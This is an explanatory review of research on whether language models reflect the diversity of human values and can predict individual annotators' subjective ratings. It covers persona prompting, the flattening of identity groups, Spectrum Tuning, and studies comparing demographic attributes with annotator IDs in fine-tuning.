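The main analysis placed people on two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In every country, people's scores centred near the middle and spread widely in all directions. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

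The study's best-known figure is that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues calculated it by taking the models' lowest score on each of the two scales and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. This defines the models' range generously, but it doesn't measure satisfaction, and the other 59% may have been happy with many responses. People's scores are also more spread out than the models' partly because each person's score is based on a third of the prompts and each model's on all of them, so people's scores contain more random variation. But chance can't explain why the models' scores cluster in one corner.

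The models could express other values when asked. In sets of four responses sampled in the usual way, only 15% contained a traditional response and 30% a survival response. Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming any, raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The variety of responses also affects training, because annotators can only choose between the responses they see. Using an automatic judge in place of annotators, the researchers fine-tuned models towards each end of the two scales. With ordinary candidate responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, but with more varied candidates they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. If a model that expresses a narrow range of values writes the candidate responses, the resulting preference data can therefore make the next model narrow too.

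### One company's models in use

Models can also differ from one another, even within one company. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, spread equally over three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the study reduced the labels to four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution.

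Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve with a similar spread for both models, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet conversation about 61% of the time. Responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality.

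The four axes account for only 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the labels came from Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 translated conversations but didn't rule out some remaining language bias.

None of this measures how well Claude fits individual users. The extra warmth may be worse for a Hindi speaker who wants blunt criticism. The researchers say they don't yet know what variation users want.

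### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to undo the narrowing with a different kind of post-training. They first compared instruction-tuned assistants with their base models on more than 90 tasks with varied answers, such as predicting a person's next survey response from earlier ones. The assistants were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tasks with one correct answer, they were more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two. The assistants could still learn from examples in the prompt, but they were worse at using them to override prior expectations.

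The new training data come from more than 40 sources and include opinions, ratings, poems and random draws of numbers. The researchers hold some sources back for testing. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several answers in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict only the answers and goes through the data once.

The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it learns to match the spread of people's answers. Each further answer gives it more information about the person or process behind the sequence, and it predicts best by adjusting to that information. The researchers leave the description out of a fifth of the sequences, so in those the model has to rely on the answers alone.

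Spectrum Tuning was applied to three base models. In a survey about how likely people were to read various books, Gemma's divergence from the human distribution was 0.063 as a base model, 0.328 as the standard assistant and 0.051 after Spectrum Tuning. In 21 such comparisons, the method beat the base model ten times, matched it ten times and did worse once. Like the standard assistants, the tuned models mostly gave valid answers, putting more than 90% of the probability on them, compared with about half for the base models. On tasks with many correct answers, the tuned Gemma gave about 40 different correct answers in 100 attempts, compared with six from the standard assistant.

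Spectrum Tuning mostly restores abilities the base model already had and makes them easier to use. The resulting models remain weaker than standard assistants on general tests of ability. One system in the 2025 competition used the method to predict individual annotators' judgements, and its results are in the section on past judgements.

### Does a narrow model predict individuals badly?

A model that gives a narrow range of answers misses the distribution of views in a population, but it may still be able to predict Grace's judgements. It might always give the same answer without information about her, yet change that answer correctly when told who she is.

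Some evidence shows that assistants can describe the range of a group's views more accurately than they reproduce it. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three assistants to answer survey questions as a typical member of various national groups, and separately asked them to estimate the percentage of the group that would give each answer. When the models answered as group members, the probabilities they gave to each answer were far too concentrated. Their stated percentages were slightly too even, but much closer to the real ones. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training generally made such estimates more accurate, but made the models worse at playing survey participants. On 37% of questions in *Speak vs. Know*, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one the model was most likely to give itself. Both studies concern groups, so they provide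 little evidence about an individual like Grace.

The *Spectrum Tuning* experiments include predictions about individuals. In one, models saw some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. The standard Gemma assistant was right 40.4% of the time and its base model 42.1%. But log loss rose from 1.50 for the base model to 4.10 for the assistant, so the typical probability given to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to 2%. The assistant was nearly as accurate as the base model but far too confident in its predictions. A developer can correct much of this overconfidence by flattening the probabilities, which leaves the top answer unchanged. In a test of which chatbot response a person would prefer, the Gemma assistant was more accurate than its base model, but the Qwen assistant was less accurate than its base model.

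The best opposing evidence comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-training made models worse at predicting individual responses in almost every comparison. Accuracy also fell, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. The average effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over successive generations of Qwen models.

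These effects are small, and they were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Assistants learn to reason correctly, which makes them worse at predicting people's mistakes, but that conflict may not arise when judging whether a joke is offensive. Post-training can also improve predictions. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human behaviour in other experiments, and it predicted responses in new experiments better than its base model. Telling a model details about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality and education, barely helped. The effect was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, and base models gained as little as assistants.

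## Prompting a model with a description of a person

Persona prompting is the simplest way to get a prediction of one person's judgement from a model. The prompt describes the person and then asks the question. If Grace from the politeness example were a 34-year-old Black woman with a college degree, it might read:

> Imagine you are a 34-year-old Black woman with a college degree. A colleague sends you the email below. How polite is it, from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite)? Answer with a number only.

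To measure the persona's effect, researchers run the same prompt without the description and compare both answers with Grace's real rating. The method needs no training and none of Grace's earlier ratings, so it works for new people, for whom an annotator ID is useless. It relies on what the model has already learned about people like her. This made it attractive as a cheap substitute for surveys. In 2023, Argyle and others suggested trying out surveys on GPT-3 before running them on people.

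### The first large tests

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Their personas included a gender, race, age range, education level and political affiliation. Adding a persona to the prompt changed many predictions, in one case more than 80% of them, but the models whose predictions changed most were not the ones that improved most.

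Two of the datasets recorded the annotators' real attributes, so Beck and colleagues could compare each prediction with the rating given by the person described. Personas improved the two best models, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. On toxicity, accuracy rose from 43% to 44% in one model and from 42% to 45% in the other. On sentiment, it rose from 34% to 37% and from 28% to 32%.

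For the other five datasets, they borrowed annotator profiles from a different dataset, used five for each text and took a majority vote. Accuracy sometimes rose too, for example from 58% to 64% on one toxicity dataset. These profiles didn't describe the people who had labelled the texts, so the gain can't come from knowing more about those people. Voting over five slightly different prompts may cancel out some errors.

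Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the persona changed 35% of one model's sentiment predictions. If adding a persona changes a model's answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has taken on that person's point of view.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that adding personas to prompts modestly improved six large models' predictions of individual ratings on average. In one toxicity dataset, personas reduced the average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Nearly all of this came from a single base model, Llama-2-70b, whose error fell from 1.70 to 0.91. The other five improved by about 0.01 on average, and GPT-4 got slightly worse. The information in the personas explained only about 3% of the variation in these ratings, too little to account for Llama's improvement, so the longer prompt probably helped it in some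 other way.

Personas worked much better on an American election survey, where a respondent's background and political attitudes predict some answers well, such as their vote for president. The best model captured about 81% of the variation that a linear regression trained on real answers could explain. But personas had little effect when the attributes explained less than 10% of the variation, as in most datasets of text judgements.

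### Naming a group can increase the error

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023; later extended to newer models) tested nine models on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. The researchers asked the models, for instance, how offensive a White person would find a text, and compared the answer with the average rating of White annotators.

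When the prompt named no demographic group, all nine models' politeness predictions were closer to White annotators' averages than to those of Black or Asian annotators, by 0.07 to 0.27 points. Some of this gap may be noise, because most emails had more White annotators than Black or Asian ones, and an average of several ratings is easier to predict than one or two ratings.

The table shows how much the error changed when the prompt named the group, for four of the models. Negative numbers are improvements.

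| Task and group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | FLAN-UL2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.13 | +0.27 |
| Offensiveness, Asian | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.11 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.03 | +0.13 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Politeness, Asian | +0.05 | −0.11 | −0.09 | +0.11 |

For offensiveness ratings, naming a White person in the prompt reduced the error in eight of the nine models, while naming a Black person reduced it in only four. One of those four was GPT-3.5, which gave no valid answer to 71% of the prompts that named a Black person, compared with 1% of those that named nobody. Its improvement is probably based on the minority of texts it rated.

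*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026), a larger study, found a similar imbalance in 23 models tested on politeness, offensiveness and the intimacy of tweets. It scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings matched the shares of a group's annotators who chose them. Personas improved ten of 11 base models, but among 12 instruction-tuned models they helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. On offensiveness, telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their similarity to Black annotators by 0.074 on average, and the drop for a Black woman was 0.087.

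The personas often exaggerated a real difference or introduced a false one. On the five-point scale, Black annotators rated comments 0.21 points more offensive than annotators did overall, but a Black persona raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.32. Women's ratings were only 0.01 above the overall average, but a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.16. Asian annotators rated emails 0.11 points less polite than average, but an Asian persona made the models rate them 0.12 points more polite.

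Whether a persona helped depended largely on how the model rated items without one. The models rated the politeness of emails about 2.5 on average, while people rated it 3.3, so a persona that raised the models' ratings brought them closer to almost everyone's. Base models overestimated offensiveness, and personas usually lowered their ratings. Even the base models' gains are therefore weak evidence that they can predict how groups differ.

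### Flattening

Even a model that predicted a group's average perfectly would have to account for differences within the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) describe models that give nearly the same answer for every member of a group, which they call flattening. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 people and compared them with answers from four models prompted with 16 identities. Topics included immigration, life as a member of the group and whether a message was toxic.

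When the answers were sorted into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Prompted to speak as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more varied accounts, and one explained that they used both "he" and "they". Making the word choice more random didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

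Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because log loss rewards a model for matching the whole distribution of texts, not just the most likely ones. All four models had also had some instruction tuning, and the comparisons of base models and assistants in the previous section suggest that post-training is at least partly responsible.

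They also found misportrayal, where some answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than what its members wrote. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A likely cause is that text naming a group is often written by people outside it. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. When the task was to judge toxicity, flattening still appeared but misportrayal didn't, because the identities made little difference to anyone's answers.

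Flattening limits how well a persona can predict individuals. Even if a single answer for a group matches the group's average exactly, it is still wrong for members who differ from that average, just as a single answer for everyone would be.

### Several perspectives for each group

One response to flattening is to generate several different members of each group. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict how a country's population will answer a survey question. The method divides the population into groups by age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant to the question. For each group, a model writes a persona and several perspectives that such a person might hold. A model then predicts an answer distribution from each perspective, and the method averages the distributions within each group and then across groups.

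Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,088 questions and 131 countries. It reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from real answers by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. Using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the distance from 0.31 to 0.21 for countries and from 0.38 to 0.27 for demographic subgroups.

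Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. If the predictions for each group were accurate, weighting by size should have worked better, so some of the benefit probably comes from using varied perspectives. Demographics also seem to contribute, since varied perspectives without demographic information usually did worse.

Other recent results for populations are mixed. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys. Personas made the predicted distributions more accurate on average, especially for questions that divided people. The best personas used the five survey variables that either correlated most strongly with the target question or were most useful to a statistical model for predicting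 it. These variables could include attitudes and behaviour, so such personas need a good deal of data from the people they describe. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports no consistent gain from personas with several attributes in two smaller models.

None of this identifies an individual's view, and Wu and colleagues say explicitly that they predict populations and not individuals.

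### Answering as a person or estimating people's answers

A model may know how people differ and still not answer as they would. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, October 2026) tests these two abilities separately in models that process both images and text. One type of prompt tells the model to answer as a particular person, while another asks it to estimate how a group answered. Chen scores the results by "relative effect", which is the change in the model's performance divided by the change in people's. If blur lowers people's accuracy by 50 points and a model's by 25, the relative effect is 0.5.

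In one experiment, people named objects in photos at eight levels of blur. Fourteen models received either the blurred photos or clear ones with a persona that stated the equivalent eyesight. The persona had no effect in any model. At the strongest blur, people did no better than chance, but models with the persona still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. Blurring the photos lowered accuracy in every model, and in seven the drop was as large as in people. Yet when Chen asked three leading models to estimate how well people with that eyesight would do, their estimates had relative effects of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.98.

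The same three models behaved similarly with optical illusions. Their own answers showed 1%, 8% and 20% of the human effect, but their estimates of people's answers showed 65% to 85% of it. This fits *Speak vs. Know*, which found that models describe a group's opinions better than they reproduce them.

Perception is a hard test for a persona, because a model given a clear photo must respond as if it didn't have one. In another of Chen's experiments, which is closer to rating emails, viewers with different languages and levels of hearing chose between two line breaks for each of 30 subtitles. Giving a model the viewer's age, gender, language, level of English and hearing changed its agreement with that viewer by at most 0.2 percentage points. Some viewers chose the better line break 23% of the time and others always chose it, but the personas' choices varied 8 to 20 times less than the viewers'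 did.

Personas can also look convincing when nobody has checked them against people. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, May 2026) had two models describe and judge 50 street scenes using 24 personas. The prompt told the models to keep their captions independent of the persona, and captions from different personas were only 2% and 4% less similar than captions from the same persona. The gap was 15% and 30% for the reasons the models gave for their judgements. The personas' economic status mattered most. The study had no matching human answers, so it shows that personas change a model's explanations but not whether the changes are realistic.

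### What prompting can show

A persona prompt can fail because the description contains too little information about the judgement, or because the model doesn't use the information well. A simple statistical model trained on the same facts helps to distinguish these causes. In Chen's experiment with 56 people with low vision, the persona stated each reader's eye-chart result, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. A regression on these facts partly predicted who would read worse than expected from the eye chart, with a correlation of 0.38. The models' answers had a correlation of at most 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the models didn't make good use of the information in the prompt. For the subtitles, the stated facts didn't predict viewers' choices even with a statistical model.

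Prompting with demographics therefore tests whether a model already has knowledge about a group and can apply it. It can't test whether the model could learn about Grace, because the prompt contains nothing about how she differs from other people of the same description. When Chen added ten of a viewer's own subtitle choices to the prompt, two of the three models recovered the human variety that was missing with personas alone. Agreement on the other 20 choices rose to between 72% and 76%, about the same as a simple predictor using the same ten choices. This is a modest result, since always picking the better-split line would match about 72% of choices. The ten choices worked just as well without the persona.

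## Fine-tuning on demographics compared with fine-tuning on identity

Where persona prompts fail, a model might still learn how groups differ by training on their members' ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by fine-tuning one model on the same ratings several times, each time with different information about the annotators. Some versions received an annotator ID, which makes it possible to compare what a model learns from an annotator's demographic attributes with what it learns from that person's own ratings.

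### The DEMO dataset

The researchers combined five existing English datasets into a collection called DEMO, with 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators and 147,648 judgements.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Judgements | Judgements per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 49 |
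| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,400 | 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

The politeness and offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES-350. Safety has three possible labels, and the other tasks use a five-point scale. The experiment uses age, gender, race and education because they are the only attributes that all five datasets record. Earlier work had reported significant demographic effects on all five tasks, so the choice of tasks should, if anything, favour demographics.

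### Four inputs and one model

In the simplest version, the model sees only the text. In the other three, a line about the annotator comes first. With all the available information, the line for Grace might read:

> Annotator: unique identifier 72, black, 30 to 34 years old, a woman, a college degree

The second version has only the attributes, the third has only the identifier, and the fourth has both. The number 72 appears next to each of Grace's ratings in the training data, so the model can learn that annotator 72 is lenient.

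The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. They replaced its final layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next word, with a prediction head, a small layer that gives a score to each possible rating. They took the rating with the highest score as the prediction, so the model always gives a valid rating, unlike some of the prompted models in the previous section.

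Adjusting all 8 billion parameters would be expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Edward Hu and others published in 2021. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, the value used here, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, but a small *r* limits the kinds of change that training can make to *W*. The constant *α*, here 16, sets the size of the correction. The prediction head and the vectors that represent each word or number in the input were trained in full.

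Fine-tuning gives slightly different results each time because it involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A random seed fixes these choices. Orlikowski and colleagues ran every combination of task, input and split with 30 seeds, 1,200 runs in total, and averaged the macro-F1 scores. This many runs let them detect small differences between inputs.

### Known annotators and new ones

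On the text split, where the model predicts how known annotators rate new texts, attributes slightly improved macro-F1 on all five tasks. IDs improved it much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone, so the attributes added nothing that the model couldn't learn from the annotator's ratings.

Even the best scores were moderate. The averages lay between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, while a model that always gives the same rating on a five-point scale scores below 0.2. Fine-tuning on the text alone beat the best prompt for a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned on most tasks. The exception was offensiveness, where one rating is so common that the text-only model learned to predict almost nothing else. Adding attributes to the prompt mostly had no effect or slightly lowered scores, though it raised the politeness score by about 3 points out of 100.

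The safety result may overstate how much IDs help, because the experiments may have included careless annotators. The paper's description of DEMO includes only the 104 annotators who remained after careless ones were removed, but its figures for the training and test sets include all 123. Some of the other 19 had given every conversation the same label, which is very easy to predict from an ID.

On the annotator split, neither attributes nor IDs improved noticeably on using the text alone. In the politeness task, for example, the researchers trained the model on 354 people and tested it on 102 others. IDs were bound to fail with new people, but the failure of attributes is more surprising, because a model that had learned how White women in their fifties rate emails should predict better how other White women in their fifties rate them.

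### Attributes as a disguised ID

Attributes can help with known people and fail with new ones if the model uses them to recognise individuals. In the opening example, the email's average rating was 3. Ana and Chloe rated it one point lower, Eve one point higher and Grace two points higher. Suppose they differ from the average in the same way on every email. Suppose also that Ana, Chloe and Eve are all White women in their fifties with college degrees, while nobody else in the data has Grace's combination of attributes. A model that learns the average shift for each combination would then make these errors:

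| | Usual difference from the average | Shift learned from attributes | Squared error without attributes | Squared error with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Chloe | −1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Eve | +1 | −0.33 | 1 | 1.78 |
| Grace | +2 | +2 | 4 | 0 |

For Grace, the attributes work exactly as well as an ID. For the other three women, they reduce the total squared error by only 11%, and they make the prediction for Eve worse. If a new annotator, Hana, had the same attributes as Grace but rated emails as Ana does, the model would add 2 points when it should subtract 1. Its squared error would be 9, compared with 1 if it made no adjustment.

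This happens even if attributes have nothing to do with how people rate. Suppose people's lasting differences from the average are independent of their attributes and have variance *τ*². If *n* annotators share a combination of attributes, learning their average difference removes *τ*²/*n* of the error on average. Someone with a unique combination gets the full benefit of an ID, and two people who share a combination each get half of it. The most common combination among the offensiveness annotators has 17 members, who would each get one seventeenth of the benefit. For a new person with the same combination, the learned shift is noise and adds *τ*²/*n* to the error on average.

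Unique combinations of demographic traits are common in these datasets. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, count 177 combinations among the 262 offensiveness annotators when they include occupation, so at least 92 annotators must have a combination that no one else shares.

To test the explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues returned to the text split and compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique with those who had the most common combinations. The latter included the 86 White women in their fifties with some college education in the sentiment data. Attributes helped most with the unique annotators and gave no consistent or substantial gain for those with common combinations. We would expect this if the model uses attributes mainly as a substitute for an annotator's ID.

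Another possible explanation the researchers mention is that people with rare combinations of attributes may have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly, in which case the attributes would be informative. Splitting the data by annotator can't test this, because a combination with only one member never appears in both the training and the test data. The researchers consider it more likely that the model uses rare combinations as annotator IDs, since real IDs help so much. A stricter test would give every annotator a randomly chosen profile and keep it fixed throughout training and testing. Any gain that remained could only come from recognising individuals.

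### Predicting how annotators split

Better predictions of individuals should also give better predictions of how opinion divides on a text. The researchers split each task's test texts into more and less contested halves, then compared predicted and actual label distributions. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a joke that five people rate 1 and five rate 5, predicting 3 for everyone gives a distance of 2.

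On contested texts, attributes brought the predictions closer to the real distributions and IDs brought them closer still. With IDs, the model did almost as well on contested texts as on the others, except in the offensiveness task. On texts where people mostly agreed, the extra information made much less difference.

The text-only model is a weak baseline in this test because a single rating for everyone can't represent disagreement. A text-only model trained to predict the whole label distribution would be a fairer comparison. The Wasserstein distance also doesn't account for who gave which rating, so the macro-F1 results are better evidence that IDs help predict individuals' ratings.

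### The ecological fallacy

Groups can differ in their average ratings even though membership is almost useless for predicting any one member's rating. Suppose the average ratings of two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. With 250 people in each group, this difference is statistically significant. But knowing someone's group explains only about 1% of the variation between people, and a random member of the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time.

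The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour holds for each of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White annotators, who are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic. A particular White annotator may not do so.

They tested whether group information adds anything once a model has learned about individuals. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 Americans, an average of 22 each, from a large collection of toxicity ratings that Kumar and others published in 2021, and reduced each rating to "toxic" or "not toxic". In the baseline model, RoBERTa, a small language model shared by all annotators, processed the text, and each annotator had a separate output layer. A second version added a layer for each demographic group between RoBERTa and the output layers,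 so that all women, for example, shared one layer. A third version had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

All three versions had a macro-F1 of about 0.68 for men and 0.62 for women. If demographics mattered, the second version should have beaten the other two. There was also no significant difference for any group in the tests with age, education and sexual orientation.

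This experiment used one attribute at a time, which could miss real patterns if, for example, the link between gender and judgement depends on education. The later *Beyond Demographics* combined four attributes and still found no gain over IDs, so coarse groups can't fully explain the result. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest there that the problem may lie less with language models than with the data, since demographics explain so little of the variation in most such datasets.

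### An experiment in which IDs didn't help

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, got nearly the opposite result from the same toxicity ratings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict each annotator's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The input could include the annotator's demographics, such as race, politics and the importance of religion to them. It could also include survey answers about their experience online, such as whether they had been a target of toxic comments. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

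| Information added to the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning on demographics reduced the error by 10%, while fine-tuning on IDs slightly increased it. The researchers split the data by comment, so most people in the test set also had ratings in the training data, and the model should have had a chance to learn from their IDs.

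*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used the same ratings with a different kind of model. A developer chooses a jury, for example six women and six men with a given mix of races and political views. The model draws annotators who fit this description, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result. When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries, the average jury had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators. These juries changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic.

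The model predicts each juror's rating from the text, a learned vector for the individual annotator, and learned vectors for the annotator's demographic groups, a design borrowed from film recommendation systems. A standard text-only model had an average error of 0.90. Adding the groups reduced it to 0.81, and adding individual annotators as well reduced it to 0.61. The improvement was largest for people whose ratings the standard model predicted least accurately. The full model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators, compared with a reduction from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

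Gordon and colleagues never tested annotator vectors without group vectors, so their results don't show whether demographics add anything to IDs. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found no gain. The two results are compatible, since demographics may add nothing once a model has individual information, even though individual information improves on demographics alone.

### Why the results conflict

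IDs most likely failed for Fleisig and colleagues because their model couldn't make use of them. When it was given the same attributes as the model in *Jury Learning*, demographics and IDs, its error was 0.80, compared with 0.61 in *Jury Learning*. Both models used the same ratings, so the ratings must contain information about individuals that Fleisig and colleagues' model missed. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes better use of a description in words than of an arbitrary number.

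That can't be a general rule, because Orlikowski and colleagues also wrote their IDs as plain text and got large gains. The table shows other differences that may have mattered.

| | Annotators | Judgements per annotator | Form of the ID | Effect of IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | 104 to 1,481 per task | 41 to 350 | Text, read by a model with 8 billion parameters | Large gain over text alone |
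| Fleisig and colleagues | About 17,000 | About 20 | Text, read by a model with 0.12 billion parameters | No gain over text alone |
| Gordon and colleagues | About 17,000 | About 20 | Learned vector | Large gain over groups alone |

Twenty judgements per person were enough when each annotator had their own vector. A small model that reads IDs as text may need more, but none of these experiments varied the model, the format and the amount of data separately.

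Chance may also have affected these results. Adding only an annotator's gender raised the error of Fleisig and colleagues' model from 0.88 to 1.0, although a well-trained model could ignore gender. This suggests that their results varied considerably between training runs, and they report only one figure for each set of inputs. On their validation data, the errors with IDs and with text alone differed by only 0.01. It's safer to conclude that IDs didn't help this model than that they harmed it.

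The gain from demographics does not seem to depend on their acting as another disguised ID. The dataset had no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. More than 91% of these sets belonged to a single person, so the full set of answers identified most annotators. But a model given only three facts about each person did as well as the one given all the demographics, with an error of 0.79: the person's race, the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. The group sizes in the paper imply that the average annotator shared all three answers with several hundred others, so using them as a disguised ID would give almost no benefit.

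So some of this gain probably reflects real patterns across people. But two of the three facts aren't demographic, and DEMO contains nothing like them. One is the person's opinion about toxic posts, which is close to the judgement the model has to predict and, unsurprisingly, predicts it better than age or education.

### Later attempts to make demographics work

Two later studies designed models specifically to learn from demographics. Xu and colleagues first repeated the approach of *Beyond Demographics* with a slightly newer Llama model. The model again captured demographic variation poorly in ratings of offensiveness and politeness, and in ratings of how doctors speak to patients. They then built a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each input to the two or three of its specialised subnetworks that seem most suitable, based partly on the annotator's demographics. This model was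 the most accurate for nearly every demographic group on offensiveness, toxicity and doctors' communication.

But their model also receives a learned vector for each annotator, and 85% to 92% of annotators appear in both the training and test data for every task except toxicity. Much of its success may therefore come from information about individuals. The toxicity result is stronger evidence that demographics help, because the overlap was only 40%. To find out how much the attributes contribute, the researchers would need to test the model without the annotator vectors.

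Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the 2023 result more directly in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that about 20 ratings are too few to train a separate output layer for each person, and that single attributes are too coarse. Their model turns each annotator's full set of attributes into a vector. Training moves two people's vectors closer together when they give a text the same label, and further apart when they disagree.

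On toxicity ratings from the same source, F1 rose from 0.49 for a text-only model to 0.65 for the model with attributes. On a hate speech dataset, it rose from 0.42 to 0.73. These figures greatly overstate the benefit of adding attributes, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the model with attributes on individual ones. The text-only model's score also depended heavily on the language model that processed the text. With RoBERTa, it scored 0.61 on toxicity and 0.70 on hate speech, compared with 0.65 and 0.71 for the model with attributes.

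The remaining gain could still come from attribute combinations that identify individual annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin used at least seven attributes, tested mostly on annotators who were also in the training data, and didn't check whether people with unique combinations benefited most. Their criticism of separate output layers is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to *Beyond Demographics*, where all annotators share one prediction head. A convincing case for attributes would need to show a gain on the annotator split or among people with common combinations. The next section covers such evidence, including October 2026 work by Wang and colleagues.

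### How far the result extends

All the annotators in DEMO live in the United States. Nationality, religion or politics might predict judgements better than the four attributes in the experiment. Demographic effects also tend to be stronger when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay people judge homophobic comments, but most texts in DEMO weren't chosen with any group in mind.

The main results come from a single model that is more than two years old. Orlikowski and colleagues repeated the text split for intimacy and offensiveness with Mistral 7B, using ten seeds, and found the same pattern. They also tried Qwen2.5, but its results were too unstable to use. A stronger model might learn more from attributes, but it can only learn patterns that are in the ratings.

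A more basic limitation of IDs is that a developer has to collect dozens of judgements from each new person and then retrain the model. In-context examples avoid the retraining but still require some judgements from the person.

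## When demographic information improves prediction

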